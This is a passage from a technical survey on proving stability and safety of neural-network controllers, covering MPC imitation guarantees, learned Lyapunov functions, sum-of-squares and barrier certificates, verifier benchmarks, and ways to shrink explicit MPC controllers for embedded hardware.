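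Schwan and colleagues then compared the direct test with the two conditions of Fabiani and Goulart on a *double integrator*, a system that is almost identical to the cart in the first section and does not come to rest by itself. The allowed error was 0.167 for convergence to some neighbourhood of the target, but only 0.001 for a neighbourhood small enough for the slope condition to apply. Larger networks met the first limit, but none met the second. The slope of the error was generally orders of magnitude above the allowed 0.044. The direct test proved convergence to the target for most of the same networks, including small ones whose error exceeded 0.167. It failed for some networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which they attribute to chance in training.

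So the success with the oscillating masses does not carry over to a system that needs active control, at least with ordinary training. For such systems, the direct test is the more promising of the two if the solver can finish it.

Every neuron and every MPC inequality adds a switch, and in experiments by Schwan and colleagues, the solving time rose roughly exponentially with the number of neurons. In the worst case, checking the network is harder than building the MPC table would have been, but the engineer gets a smaller and faster controller. Schwan and colleagues cite an earlier result for a system with two states and one input, in which a network needed 17 kilobytes and 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 518 kilobytes and 12.9 milliseconds for the table.

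### Guarantees from samples

The mixed-integer encoding requires a linear or piecewise-affine system and piecewise-linear activations. For nonlinear systems, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) combined the disturbance argument with statistics in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They tested the method on a two-state model of a chemical reactor in which the controller adjusts the coolant flow.

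1. They designed a robust MPC law that tolerates input errors up to 0.0051.
2. They solved it at 1.6 million states and trained a tanh network on the results.
3. They simulated the reactor under the network from 34,980 random starting states. At every step, they checked whether the network's action was within 0.0051 of the MPC action.

The network stayed within the tolerance along 99.87% of the trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such an observed fraction is likely to be from the true one. For p trajectories and a 1% chance of being wrong, the margin is

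√(ln 200 / 2p)

which here is 0.87 percentage points. Hertneck and colleagues conclude, with 99% confidence, that the network is stable and respects the limits from at least 99% of starting states. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer. The finished network needs 3 milliseconds per action, against 0.71 seconds for solving the MPC problem.

This guarantee leaves out several things that the deterministic proofs provide. It doesn't identify the starting states that may fail, so nobody can avoid them. It also depends on how Hertneck and colleagues drew the states, which was uniformly from the set where the MPC problem has a solution. A real plant may start most often from one corner of that set, and that corner may contain most of the failures. More simulations would have helped only a little. About 45 trajectories broke the tolerance, so even an unlimited number of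 samples would have raised the figure only to around 99.87%. (Some of those 45 may still have converged, since exceeding the tolerance does not prove instability.)

At least each sample in this scheme is a whole trajectory. Guarantees about single states are weaker, because a trajectory passes through many states and the guarantee may fail at one of them. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) extend the test based on extra cost to nonlinear systems and use samples to bound the network's cost. Their result holds for a chosen proportion of states, and they point out that this does not by itself establish an invariant set or convergence.

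Alsmeier and colleagues replace the statistical check with dense training data. If the network's error is at most ε_D at every training point, then its error at any other state is at most

ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) × distance to the nearest training point

where the two L's are the Lipschitz constants of the MPC law and the network. For a reactor with four states they allowed an error of 0.05, which is 10% of the input range. With ε_D = 0.01 and Lipschitz constants of 3.15 and 3.5, no state could be more than 0.006 from a training point. Covering the set took 6,417,883 points, each of which required solving an MPC problem.

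The number of points grows exponentially with the number of states. At the same spacing, eight states with similar ranges would need around 40 trillion points, whereas the mixed-integer programs for an eight-state chain of masses finished in under an hour. The bound is also loose, since the largest error over 16,000 test evaluations was 0.0009, almost sixty times smaller. It relies on an estimate of the MPC law's Lipschitz constant, which Alsmeier and colleagues obtained by measuring slopes at 10,000 points. Those measurements could miss a steeper place. Their theorem also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth piece of the MPC law, which dense coverage alone does not ensure.

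### The need for a trusted MPC law

All these methods start from an MPC law already proved stable, and the network's proof is no more reliable than that one. If the model is wrong, both the MPC law and the network are wrong. Model errors and outside disturbances also use up the same margin as the approximation error. If the scalar system actually grows by 25% per step, a network that saturates at 0.95 shrinks the region of attraction further, from |x| < 4 to |x| < 3.8.

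Many learned controllers are not trained to imitate an MPC law. An engineer may use reinforcement learning because the task is hard to write as an MPC problem, for instance when the input is a camera image. Designing an MPC law afterwards for comparison, where possible, might not help. A network that reaches the target in a different way will differ greatly from the MPC law at many states and fail the error condition, however well it works. The direct test is less strict, but it still requires the MPC cost to fall at every step. A good controller may temporarily raise that cost, and proving its stability then requires a different Lyapunov function.

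## How can a network be proved stable when there is no MPC law to compare it with?

Reinforcement learning produces a network but no optimal cost, so a Lyapunov function for the stability proof has to be found some other way. The methods below work regardless of how the controller was designed. They use its weights and a model of the system to analyze the two as a single closed loop.

### One quadratic function per region

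When the model is linear and the controller is a ReLU network, the closed loop is piecewise-affine, so the next state in region i is A_i x + a_i. Around 2000, control theorists developed a method to prove such systems stable by searching for a Lyapunov function V with a separate quadratic formula in each region.

Let x̄ be the state with a 1 appended, so that one matrix P_i can hold the quadratic, linear and constant terms of V = x̄ᵀP_i x̄. Let Ā_i be the matrix that takes x̄ to its successor. If the system can move from region i to region j in one step, V has to fall during that move:

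x̄ᵀ(P_i − Ā_iᵀP_jĀ_i)x̄ > 0

This only has to hold for the states that make the move. They form a polyhedron, which we can write as E_ij x̄ ≥ 0. The usual trick is to subtract a term that is never negative on this polyhedron and require the rest to be positive for every vector:

P_i − Ā_iᵀP_jĀ_i − E_ijᵀU_ijE_ij ≻ 0

Here U_ij is a symmetric matrix without negative entries, and ≻ 0 means that the quadratic form of the matrix is positive for every nonzero vector. P and U appear linearly in the inequalities, so we can search for them together with a *semidefinite program*, an optimisation problem with such matrix inequalities as constraints. Similar inequalities make V positive. In regions that touch the target, x replaces x̄, because V must be zero at the target.

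The scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u under its saturated law has three regions and therefore nine conceivable moves, but only five of them occur. From the middle region, the system stays in the middle. From an outer region, it either stays there or enters the middle, because a step from x = 1.25 or more never ends below 0.5. The formula V = x² happens to work in all three regions. In the right-hand region, V falls by

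x² − (1.2x − 1)² = −0.44x² + 2.4x − 1

This is negative for x above 5, so it cannot be positive for every x. But it also equals

0.44(x − 1.25)(4 − x) + 0.09(x − 1.25) + 1.3125

and between 1.25 and 4 none of these terms can be negative. The numbers 0.44 and 0.09 play the role of the entries of U.

With M regions there can be up to M² moves. The chain of masses in the previous section, with 2,235 critical regions, has almost 5 million pairs of regions, and a network with as many regions as ACAS Xu would have about 1.6 billion pairs. A linear program can rule out an impossible pair, and most systems can reach only a few regions in one short time step. However, every remaining pair adds its own matrix of multipliers to one large semidefinite program. The test is also only sufficient, so the system may still be stable if the solver finds no solution. The engineer can then only split some regions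 and try again.

### Training a Lyapunov function

A neural network can also serve as the Lyapunov function. Its training alternates with checking:

1. Sample states and train a candidate V to meet the Lyapunov conditions at those states.
2. Let a verifier check the conditions over the whole domain.
3. If the verifier finds states that violate a condition, add these counterexamples to the training data and train again.
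4. Stop when the verifier finds none.

Yarbrough and colleagues use this loop in Hyperlyve. Their systems run in continuous time, where the model gives the rate of change f(x) of the state instead of the next state. V then changes at the rate ∇V · f(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V. The training minimises

V(0)² + average of φ(−V(x)) + 1.5 × average of φ(∇V · f(x))

where φ is a smooth version of ReLU. Because φ is slightly positive even for negative arguments, states that only just meet a condition still add to the loss, which pushes V towards a safety margin. After each round, the tool shifts the output constant so that V is exactly zero at the target. It also moves each counterexample to the decrease condition to the worst violation nearby before adding it to the data.

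One of their examples is a system with two states:

rate of change of x₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂

rate of change of x₂ = −x₂

Every trajectory of the system converges to zero, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that it has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. An early candidate network with eight neurons violated at least one Lyapunov condition in ten of its sixteen regions. The loop later found a network with two layers of eight neurons that is a valid Lyapunov function on a box.

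The loop is not guaranteed to end. It can't succeed if the system is unstable, because no Lyapunov function exists, and it may fail on a stable system if the network chosen to represent the function is too small. Even after a hundred failed rounds, the engineer can't tell which is the reason.

### Checking a candidate at its corners

Take V = |x| for the scalar system, written as a network with two neurons:

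V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On the domain from −4 to 4, V has a kink at 0, and the control law has kinks at −1.25 and 1.25. The value of V at the next state could also have a kink where the next state crosses 0, but this happens only at x = 0. These three points divide the domain into four intervals. On each interval, V and its change over one step are both affine, so they take their largest and smallest values at the endpoints.

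| Piece | Next state | Change in V | At the left end | At the right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1.25 | 1.2x + 1 | −0.2x − 1 | −0.2 | −0.75 |
| −1.25 to 0 | 0.4x | 0.6x | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0 to 1.25 | 0.4x | −0.6x | 0 | −0.75 |
| 1.25 to 4 | 1.2x − 1 | 0.2x − 1 | −0.75 | −0.2 |

At every endpoint except 0, V is positive and its change is negative. At 0, the change must be zero. On the two inner pieces, the change is zero at one end and negative at the other, so it is negative everywhere in between. Checking these five points therefore proves convergence from every state in the interval, including those arbitrarily close to the target. Since V equals 4 at both ends of the interval, the interval is the set where V ≤ 4, and it is invariant.

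The same test also finds errors. On the domain from −6 to 6, the change at x = 6 is +0.2, which is a counterexample. If training had produced ReLU(x − 0.01) instead of ReLU(x), V would be zero between 0 and 0.01, and the test would detect this at the corner x = 0.01.

With more states, the pieces are polyhedra, and their corners take the place of the endpoints. Hyperlyve lists the regions of V and then tests positivity this way. The decrease condition takes more work because the dynamics in its examples are nonlinear. Within a region, ∇V is constant, so the tool only has to bound a fixed weighted sum of the components of f. It first runs a quick local search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it draws a box around the region and computes an affine upper bound on ∇V · f(x) over the box. If this bound is negative everywhere in the region, the region passes. Otherwise, the tool cuts the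 box in half and repeats the procedure on each half.

In continuous time the state cannot jump, so the decrease condition involves one region at a time, not the pairs of regions used in the quadratic method. In a discrete-time system like the scalar one, the pairs still matter, because they produce the extra kinks where the next state crosses a boundary of V.

### Checking the whole domain at once

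A verifier can also work without listing the regions. α,β-CROWN, a widely used tool for checking neural networks, starts from a box of inputs and computes bounds on every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. If the final bound is inconclusive, the tool splits the problem by branch and bound, as the mixed-integer solvers in the previous section do.

The simplest bounds, which give an interval for each quantity, show why the range of x has to be split. For x between 1.25 and 4 in the scalar example, V(x) lies between 1.25 and 4, and V at the next state lies between 0.5 and 3.8. From these intervals alone, V could rise by as much as 3.8 − 1.25 = 2.55. In fact it always falls by at least 0.2, but the intervals don't include the information that both values come from the same x. Near x = 4, the pieces have to be narrower than 0.2 before the interval bound on the change in V becomes negative.

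α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds instead of plain intervals, and these would settle this piece immediately. But nonlinear dynamics and undecided neurons loosen linear bounds too. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that bounding V and the dynamics together over a whole domain loosens them quickly, and that listing the regions first avoids the part of the problem that comes from V.

They tested this on finished Lyapunov functions, on the same machine and with the same time limit as in their enumeration benchmark. α,β-CROWN and a second general verifier, Vibecheck, could also use a data-centre GPU.

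| System | States | α,β-CROWN (s) | Vibecheck (s) | Hyperlyve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with network controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 | over 1 hour | 3.4 |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 |

Hyperlyve's developers ran this comparison themselves, using piecewise-affine functions from their own training loop. Other groups mostly use α,β-CROWN on smooth Lyapunov functions, where it might do better. Still, the difference between three seconds and more than an hour is too large to blame on poor settings.

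The tools differ less on bad candidates. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, all three found a counterexample in about two seconds. Within 12 seconds, Hyperlyve had found 221, one for each violating region, which gives the next round of training many more counterexamples to learn from. The times differed more on the hardest case, a robot-arm candidate that was wrong in only one region. Hyperlyve found the error in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck ran out of time.

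### Sums of squares

Another approach finds V and its proof in the same step. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative, and a semidefinite program can search for such a decomposition. To use this on a ReLU network, one has to describe each neuron with polynomials. If v is the neuron's weighted sum and y its output, then y = ReLU(v) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y − v ≥ 0 and y(y − v) = 0

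Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) use this description in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*. They treat every neuron's output as an extra variable and require

V(x) − V(x⁺) − ‖x‖² = sum of squares + nonnegative terms + zero terms

Each nonnegative term is a sum of squares times a quantity that is always nonnegative for the neurons, such as y − v. Each zero term is any polynomial times a quantity that is always zero, such as y(y − v). The earlier decomposition with 0.44 and 0.09 has the same structure. V may contain neuron outputs, so it can have kinks where the controller does.

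A decrease on a limited set does not by itself prove stability. The system x⁺ = 2x is unstable, yet the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 decreases at every step from any nonzero state between −½ and ½. For example, it falls from 3.18 at x = 0.1 to 3.14 at x = 0.2. This happens because V has a peak at the target instead of a minimum, so it falls as the system moves away. The standard remedy is a second program that searches for a set where V ≤ c that contains the target and lies inside the tested set. Such a set is invariant, meaning that a system that starts in it stays in it. In this example, any set where V ≤ c that contains 0 extends at least to |x| = 2.83, which is outside the tested set, so the second program correctly fails.

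Hyperlyve rules out a peak by checking that V is positive away from the target, but the size of the set still matters. Yarbrough and colleagues count their whole box as certified. For the two-state system above, with both states between −10 and 10, x₁ increases at a rate of 90 at the corner (10, 10), so the system leaves the box, and the certificate doesn't cover what happens outside. It proves convergence only from the largest set where V ≤ c that fits inside the box. (This particular system does converge from everywhere, but the certificate does not show it.)

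*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) combines the two programs and enlarges the invariant set step by step. The example is an unstable system with two states and a limited input, which no controller can stabilise once the second state reaches 2. The network has two hidden layers of five neurons and imitates a robust MPC law, but the proof never uses that law. After seven rounds, the proved region of attraction was smaller than the set of states where the MPC problem has a solution, but it contained some states outside that set, which a proof by comparison with MPC could not have covered.

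*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applies the method to a real machine, a small two-wheeled balancing robot with four states. The robot's Raspberry Pi was too slow to solve the MPC problem, so the group trained a network with layers of 18, 12 and 6 neurons on about 2.3 million MPC solutions. The sum-of-squares programs proved local stability and gave a region of attraction large enough to be useful. In five test runs, the robot's typical distance from its target position was 1.7 centimetres, compared with 2.8 for a standard linear controller, although its speed and tilt varied more. The proof covers a linear model of the robot that leaves out the play in the gears and the errors of the state estimator.

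The size of a sum-of-squares program depends on the number of neurons, not the number of regions, which helps when a network has many regions, but the program still grows fast as neurons are added. The robot's problem has 86 variables, including those for the two neurons that limit the voltage, because each neuron appears once for the present state and once for the next. A full set of terms up to degree two would have 3,828 terms, so the authors chose a smaller set, at the risk of missing a proof that needs the others. They leave larger networks to future work. Smooth activations such as tanh don't satisfy any polynomial equation, so the method can only enclose them between polynomial bounds or replace them with similar functions that do satisfy one.

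### Hyperlyve's stability benchmark

Yarbrough and colleagues also timed the whole loop of training and checking, and compared it with three other tools. Fossil trains polynomial Lyapunov functions, LyZNet trains smooth networks, and a two-stage method first estimates the region of attraction and then checks its function with α,β-CROWN. The times below for the two-stage method include both stages.

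| System | States | Regions of V | Hyperlyve (s) | Fossil (s) | LyZNet (s) | Two-stage (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example, x₁ up to 10 | 2 | 73 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 |
| Two-state example, x₁ up to 100 | 2 | 246 | 19 | over 1 hour | 175 | over 1 hour |
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 37 | 11 | 703 | 318 | 595 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 43 | over 1 hour | 251 | 425 |
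| Robot arm with network controller | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | failed |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 85 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 150 | not run |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 46 | 10.3 | 112 | not run | not run |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 131 | 13 | 642 | not run | not run |
| Epidemic model | 10 | 107 | 77 | over 1 hour | not run | not run |

The robot arm has two joints, and its four states are the two joint angles and their speeds. The certified box allows each angle to deviate by up to 22.5 degrees. Hyperlyve took 53 minutes, close to the time limit. Checking the finished function takes only 143 seconds, so most of the 53 minutes must have gone into training and checking earlier candidates.

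The number of states predicts the difficulty poorly. The ten-state epidemic model has quadratic dynamics and needed a function with only 107 regions. The Lorenz function has more than three times as many regions as the robot arm's, but each region of the arm's function took roughly forty times as long to check, judging by the times for the finished functions. The arm's equations contain sines, cosines and a matrix inverse, and the network controller adds four layers of 64 neurons.

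The regions in this table are those of the Lyapunov function. Both network controllers use tanh, so they have no regions to enumerate, and Hyperlyve treats them as part of the nonlinear dynamics f. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well one could enumerate a large controller. But it suggests that enumerating the controller may be unnecessary, because a small Lyapunov network can certify a larger controller.

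Only these two systems have a network controller. The arm's controller was trained with a method that aims to make trajectories converge towards each other, so it was probably easier to certify than a typical controller trained by reinforcement learning. The loop still needs to be tested on controllers trained only for reward, where it may not work as well.

### At the target and on the boundaries

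At the target, f is zero, so V's rate of change is also zero, and close to the target it is only slightly negative. Bounds computed over boxes are often too loose to show that it is negative there. With interval bounds in the scalar example, a piece that starts at a small distance a from the target passes only if it ends before 2.5a. The pieces therefore have to keep shrinking towards the target, and no finite number of them can reach it.

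Numerical verifiers therefore leave a small hole around the target unchecked. Hyperlyve's hole extends 0.000001 in each direction. Yarbrough and colleagues put the holes at about 0.0001 for Fossil, 0.01 for LyZNet and 0.1 for the two-stage method, though the last figure uses a different scale. None of these checks proves that V decreases inside the hole, so Hyperlyve's computation shows that the system comes extremely close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

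For most machines, a millionth of a unit is far below the accuracy of any sensor. Where a full proof matters, an engineer can often complete it by hand. If the dynamics are smooth at the target and their linear approximation is stable, a quadratic Lyapunov function for the approximation also works for the real system in some neighbourhood. The engineer must then show that this neighbourhood covers the hole with a margin. The sum-of-squares method needs no hole, because it requires V to fall by at least ‖x‖² at every step. But its solver has a numerical tolerance of 0.000001, so a rigorous proof would still need a check of the rounding.

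The boundaries between regions also need checking, because V has no single gradient there. The theorem behind Hyperlyve assumes only that V strictly decreases inside the regions, and concludes that V does not increase on the boundaries. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a trajectory cannot circle forever along boundaries at constant V, because its path would have corners, which smooth dynamics cannot follow. This seems right for systems with two or three states, but with four or more, a boundary can contain a flat two-dimensional area of constant V, which could contain a smooth loop.

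In practice, the software closes this gap because its upper bounds hold on the edges of each region as well as inside it. When the bounds are negative, V decreases strictly on the boundaries too. The theorem as stated requires a smooth closed loop, which excludes ReLU controllers because they make the closed loop change direction abruptly at region boundaries. If V decreases strictly on the boundaries, the proof no longer needs smoothness and can cover ReLU controllers.

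### How hard is the check in principle?

Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a given ReLU network for positivity is *co-NP-complete*, and so is checking the decrease condition. A single state that violates a condition is enough to prove that the network fails it, but there may be no short proof that a network satisfies it. Both problems are as hard as any in co-NP, so no algorithm can check every network quickly unless P = NP.

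The two conditions are hard to check for different reasons. Positivity is easy to check once the corners of all regions are known, so the difficulty lies in finding the regions. The decrease condition is hard to check even for a single region with quadratic dynamics, because maximising a quadratic function over a polyhedron is hard. A short list of regions therefore doesn't guarantee a quick check, which fits the robot arm's long time per region.

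Both results concern the worst case, so neither predicts how long a particular check will take. Most of the finished functions in the benchmark took seconds. Both results also apply only to checking a given V. Deciding whether the closed loop is stable is a separate problem, and Detailleur, Ducard and Onder cite a proof that it is NP-hard in general, even when the controller has a single neuron.

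Yarbrough and colleagues also call their method sound and complete. Completeness requires unlimited splitting and a strict decrease in V. If V's largest rate of change in a region is exactly zero, the upper bounds on it may approach zero forever without becoming negative.

### Safety without convergence

Sometimes it is enough to show that a system never enters a dangerous state. The taxiing aircraft from the section on enumeration can settle in two places, so no Lyapunov function can prove that it always returns to the centreline. It might still be possible to prove that it never leaves the runway.

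The tool for this is a *barrier certificate*, a function h that is nonnegative at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe state. The set where h ≥ 0 must also be invariant. The system may circle inside this set forever, and h need not increase or decrease along the way.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give an exact test for ReLU networks in continuous time. A continuous trajectory can leave the set only by crossing the surface where h = 0, so only the regions that this surface passes through matter. In each of them h has a constant gradient w, and the condition is

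w · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0 in that region

The condition means that the system never moves outwards through the set's surface. Under mild assumptions about the set's shape, it is necessary and sufficient for invariance, so one violation proves that the set is not invariant.

To find the relevant regions, the algorithm takes one safe and one unsafe state and repeatedly halves the line between them until it locates the surface separating them. It then follows the surface from region to region. If the system is linear, a linear program determines whether each region contains a violation. For other systems, a numerical search looks for violations, and if it finds none, a logic solver tries to prove there are none. When the dynamics include functions such as sines, the solver's proofs are reliable, but a possible violation it reports may only reflect its numerical tolerance.

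Ren and colleagues tested systems with two to six states and determined whether each certificate was valid. An earlier method that made no simplifying assumptions about the ReLU's derivative could verify only five of the seven certificates for the two-state system and none for the other systems. But the new method's running time rises steeply, from 4 seconds for a two-state certificate with 32 neurons to 6 minutes for a six-state certificate with two layers of 8 neurons, and more than 8 hours for one with two layers of 12.

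The shortcut of checking only the boundary fails for discrete-time systems, because the state can jump across it in one step. Suppose a controller for the scalar system should keep x between −4 and 4 and acts correctly at both ends, but outputs +1 by mistake at x = 3.5. The next state is 5.2, which is outside the set, even though the controller passes every test on the boundary. A discrete-time certificate therefore has to cover every state in the set, as the endpoint test for V = |x| did.

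## Can a controller's complexity be limited before it is built?

Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run much industrial machinery, usually have only 2 to 8 kilobytes of memory. *Súbor 10 vybraných najvýznamnejších vedeckých prác* (Kvasnica, 2021), a collection of ten control papers, includes an example with four states, one input and 230 critical regions. Its table takes 9,290 numbers, or about 40 per region. At four bytes per number, an 8-kilobyte device can hold about 50 regions if it stores nothing else.

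An engineer working within hardware limits starts with the largest number of regions the memory can hold and the longest search the sampling interval allows. Slides from the Automatic Control Laboratory recommend explicit MPC for problems with about 1,000 regions or fewer, which in practice means three to six states. One of the laboratory's building controllers has 30 regions, few enough to run in a light switch.

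However, nobody knows the number of regions until the computation has finished. In one example from the slides, with two states and one input, changing only the cost weight on the input gave tables with 11, 39 and 315 regions. Stopping the exact algorithm when the memory is full would leave the device with no entry for some states. So the engineer can only check whether an exact table fits the budget after computing it.

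### Why critical regions multiply

Each planned input has three possibilities, as in the earlier count for a horizon of two, so a controller with m inputs and a horizon of N steps has up to 3ᵐᴺ combinations of active limits. For one input, the maximum is 243 combinations with a horizon of five and 59,049 with a horizon of ten. For two inputs and a horizon of ten, it is 3.5 billion. Limits on the predicted states raise the maximum further.

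The number of states also matters because it affects how many combinations of active constraints appear in the table. The slides represent each combination as a cone in a high-dimensional space. As the state varies, the problem data trace out a flat slice through this space, and the table contains only the combinations whose cones the slice meets. With one state the slice is a line, so the scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u has only 41 regions for a horizon of 20, out of at least 3.5 billion combinations. With two states the slice is a plane, which can meet many more cones. In the Automatic Control Laboratory's example plots, the number of regions grows into the thousands as the number of states increases to four or the number of inputs to six, and into the hundreds as the horizon increases to ten.

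### Making the table smaller

Shortening the horizon is the simplest remedy, but the proof then covers fewer starting states, as the scalar system showed.

*Move blocking* keeps the long prediction but forces some of the planned inputs to be equal. With ten steps and only three free moves, a single input has at most 27 combinations of active limits instead of 59,049. However, this can break the stability proof. If every plan must have the form a, a, b, b, the shifted sequence is a, b, b followed by a new input. That sequence usually doesn't have the required form, so the optimiser can't choose it. The controller may still be stable, but the engineer needs another argument to prove it.

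Two other remedies leave the control law unchanged. One is merging, which combines regions that have the same first action. It reduces the scalar system's 41 regions to three. Kvasnica notes that finding the best way to merge a large table is a hard combinatorial problem.

The other exact remedy removes *saturated* regions, where the action is constantly at a limit. These can make up most of a table's area. In Li and You's two-state example, the input is at a limit on 72% of the invariant set they study. For the scalar system, the device can store only the middle region's formula and, everywhere else, push left if x is positive and right if x is negative. With more states, the regions at the upper and lower limits can have complicated shapes. Kvasnica and co-authors look for a polynomial that is positive on one group and negative on the other. If they find one, the device needs to store only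 the unsaturated regions and the polynomial.

If the table is still too large, the engineer can replace the law with a simpler one. At a given state, many different actions will usually lower the Lyapunov function. The set of all state-action pairs that lower it by a required factor is called a *stability tube*, and any law that stays inside the tube is stable. In the scalar system, if V = |x| must shrink by at least 1% per step, the tube for positive x contains every action between −2.19x and −0.21x, provided the action also respects the input limits. The linear law u = −0.25x stays inside this tube for every |x| up to 4, so a single number can replace the table. The linear law is slower, however. From x = 4, it takes 72 steps to bring the state within 0.1 of the target, compared with 11 for the MPC law.

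Kvasnica and co-authors use one linear program to search for a polynomial inside the tube. For the controller with 230 regions, they found the law u = −0.0715x₁, which requires storing one number instead of 9,290. Performance dropped by 35% in the worst case. That system is an easy example because it comes to rest without any control. In a test on 300 random systems whose dynamics switch between two linear models, the tube had a suitable shape in 62% of cases, and the linear program then succeeded in 81%.

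The Automatic Control Laboratory's slides describe a method in which the designer specifies the number of regions, M. The method approximates the minimum MPC cost from below by a convex function with flat facets, adding one facet at a time where the approximation is worst. The M facets define M regions, and inside each region the controller interpolates between optimal actions computed at the corners. The law is stable if its cost always exceeds the minimum by less than one stage cost, the same condition that the previous sections used for imitation networks. Convex optimisation can check this without the exact table. Stability requires some minimum M, so the specified number may be too small.

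For the 71-kilobyte table in the first section, the approximate law fills 26 kilobytes and takes 1,234 operations per action instead of about 10,700. But according to the slides, such approximations don't significantly increase the number of states explicit MPC can handle.

### Solving online with a fixed number of steps

A device can also keep the solver and limit how long it runs. When the only constraints are limits on the inputs, the *projected gradient method* does this with very simple operations. It starts from any plan z, takes a step downhill, clips each planned input to its limits and repeats:

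z ← clip(z − (Hz + Fx)/L)

H and F are the matrices of the MPC problem. L and μ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H, and L is also the largest curvature of the cost. Each repetition multiplies the distance to the best plan by at most 1 − μ/L, because the gradient step shrinks distances by that factor and clipping never increases them. Neither L nor μ depends on the state, so the engineer can compute a worst-case number of repetitions before the device runs.

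For the scalar system with a horizon of two, L is about 13.1 and μ about 2.75, so the factor is 0.79. A plan of zeros is at most √2 away from the best plan. Starting from zeros, the method brings every planned input within 0.001 of its optimal value in 31 repetitions, using fewer than 400 operations. A problem with two inputs and a horizon of 20 would need a 40 × 40 matrix and about 1,600 multiplications per repetition, while its table could in principle have 3⁴⁰ regions.

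The remaining error acts like the approximation error of an imitation network, so the same stability argument applies. Each repetition amounts to one layer of a ReLU network, as in the unravelled network of Drummond and colleagues, but here the engineer can bound the largest error in advance.

Richter, Jones and Morari published certified bounds of this kind in 2012 for the *fast gradient method*, whose number of repetitions grows with the square root of L/μ instead of L/μ. Karg and Lucia write that variants of this method have been very successful in embedded MPC, including on low-cost microcontrollers. The method is limited mainly by the type of constraint, because clipping enforces input limits, but projecting a plan onto limits on the predicted states, or onto a terminal set, is itself an optimisation problem. A badly conditioned problem, where L/μ is large, can also need too many repetitions.

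### What a network's architecture determines

A network's memory and evaluation time follow directly from its architecture. With n states, m control inputs and H hidden layers of M neurons each, it has

(n + 1)M + (H − 1)(M + 1)M + (M + 1)m

weights and constants. Evaluating it takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, whatever the state and whatever the training produced. An engineer can therefore fix both figures before collecting any data.

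Karg and Lucia compared several controllers on two systems with four states and one input. One is a pair of masses joined by springs, whose exact table has 2,317 regions. The other is an inverted pendulum on a cart, whose exact table has 1,638. They measured how long each controller took to bring the system to the target, averaged over 10,000 simulations and relative to the exact table's time.

| Controller | Masses: memory (kB) | Masses: settling time | Pendulum: memory (kB) | Pendulum: settling time |
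|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 691.9 | 1.000 | 444.7 | 1.000 |
| Shorter-horizon regions, refitted formulas | 431.8 | 1.020 | 191.5 | 1.897 |
| Same method, still shorter horizon | 38.3 | 1.113 | 137.1 | 2.273 |
| Cubic polynomial | 2.00 | 1.407 | 2.00 | 2.276 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 2.02 | 1.125 | 5.63 | 1.060 |
| Network with six hidden layers | 1.93 | 1.015 | 4.77 | 1.038 |

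The deep network that controls the masses has six neurons per layer and 247 weights and constants. It uses about 0.28% of the table's memory and settles the masses only 1.5% more slowly. For the pendulum, the deep network uses 1.07% of the table's memory.

The table would look somewhat better with a search tree, but the software could not build one for horizons of three or more. For shorter horizons, trees saved around a quarter of the memory, which would hardly close a gap of a factor of 90 or more. The gap would also be smaller on a real microcontroller, because the complete code for the masses network took 23.2 kilobytes, about twelve times as much as its weights. Each evaluation took 1.6 milliseconds.

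The comparison also leaves out stability guarantees, which Karg and Lucia put out of scope. They used simulations to estimate where the networks respect the limits. For the masses, they found an ellipsoid covering about 70% of the starting states that work with the exact table. With confidence above 99.9%, a trajectory starting inside it has at least a 98.5% probability of respecting the limits. For the pendulum, the ellipsoid covers 53% and the probability is at least 97%.

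### How large a network is guaranteed to be enough?

A size limit is useful only if a network within that limit can control the system adequately. Li and You proved an upper bound on the width and depth a network needs to approximate an MPC law with closed-loop guarantees. Their bound doesn't explicitly depend on the number of critical regions, unlike the size of a network converted exactly from a table.

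Where the MPC action is exactly at an input limit, even a tiny error can push the network's action beyond it. The network is therefore trained to match the MPC action moved a distance ε inside the limits. If the network's action is always within ε of this target, it never breaks a limit, and for a single input between −1 and 1 it differs from the original MPC law by at most 2ε.

The second step works out how much total error δ the closed loop can tolerate, which the next subsection explains. The third applies a theorem by Shen and colleagues on how well ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function. Let n be the number of states, m the number of control inputs, D the radius of the set of starting states and S the steepest slope of the MPC law. Let r be the ratio between the largest and smallest distances from zero to the edge of the permitted inputs. Choose whole numbers w and d such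 that

w²d² log₃(w + 2) ≥ (524 √(nm) r D S / δ)ⁿ

Then there is a suitable network of depth 11d + 19 + 2n and, unless w is very small, width m × 3ⁿ⁺³ × (w + 2).

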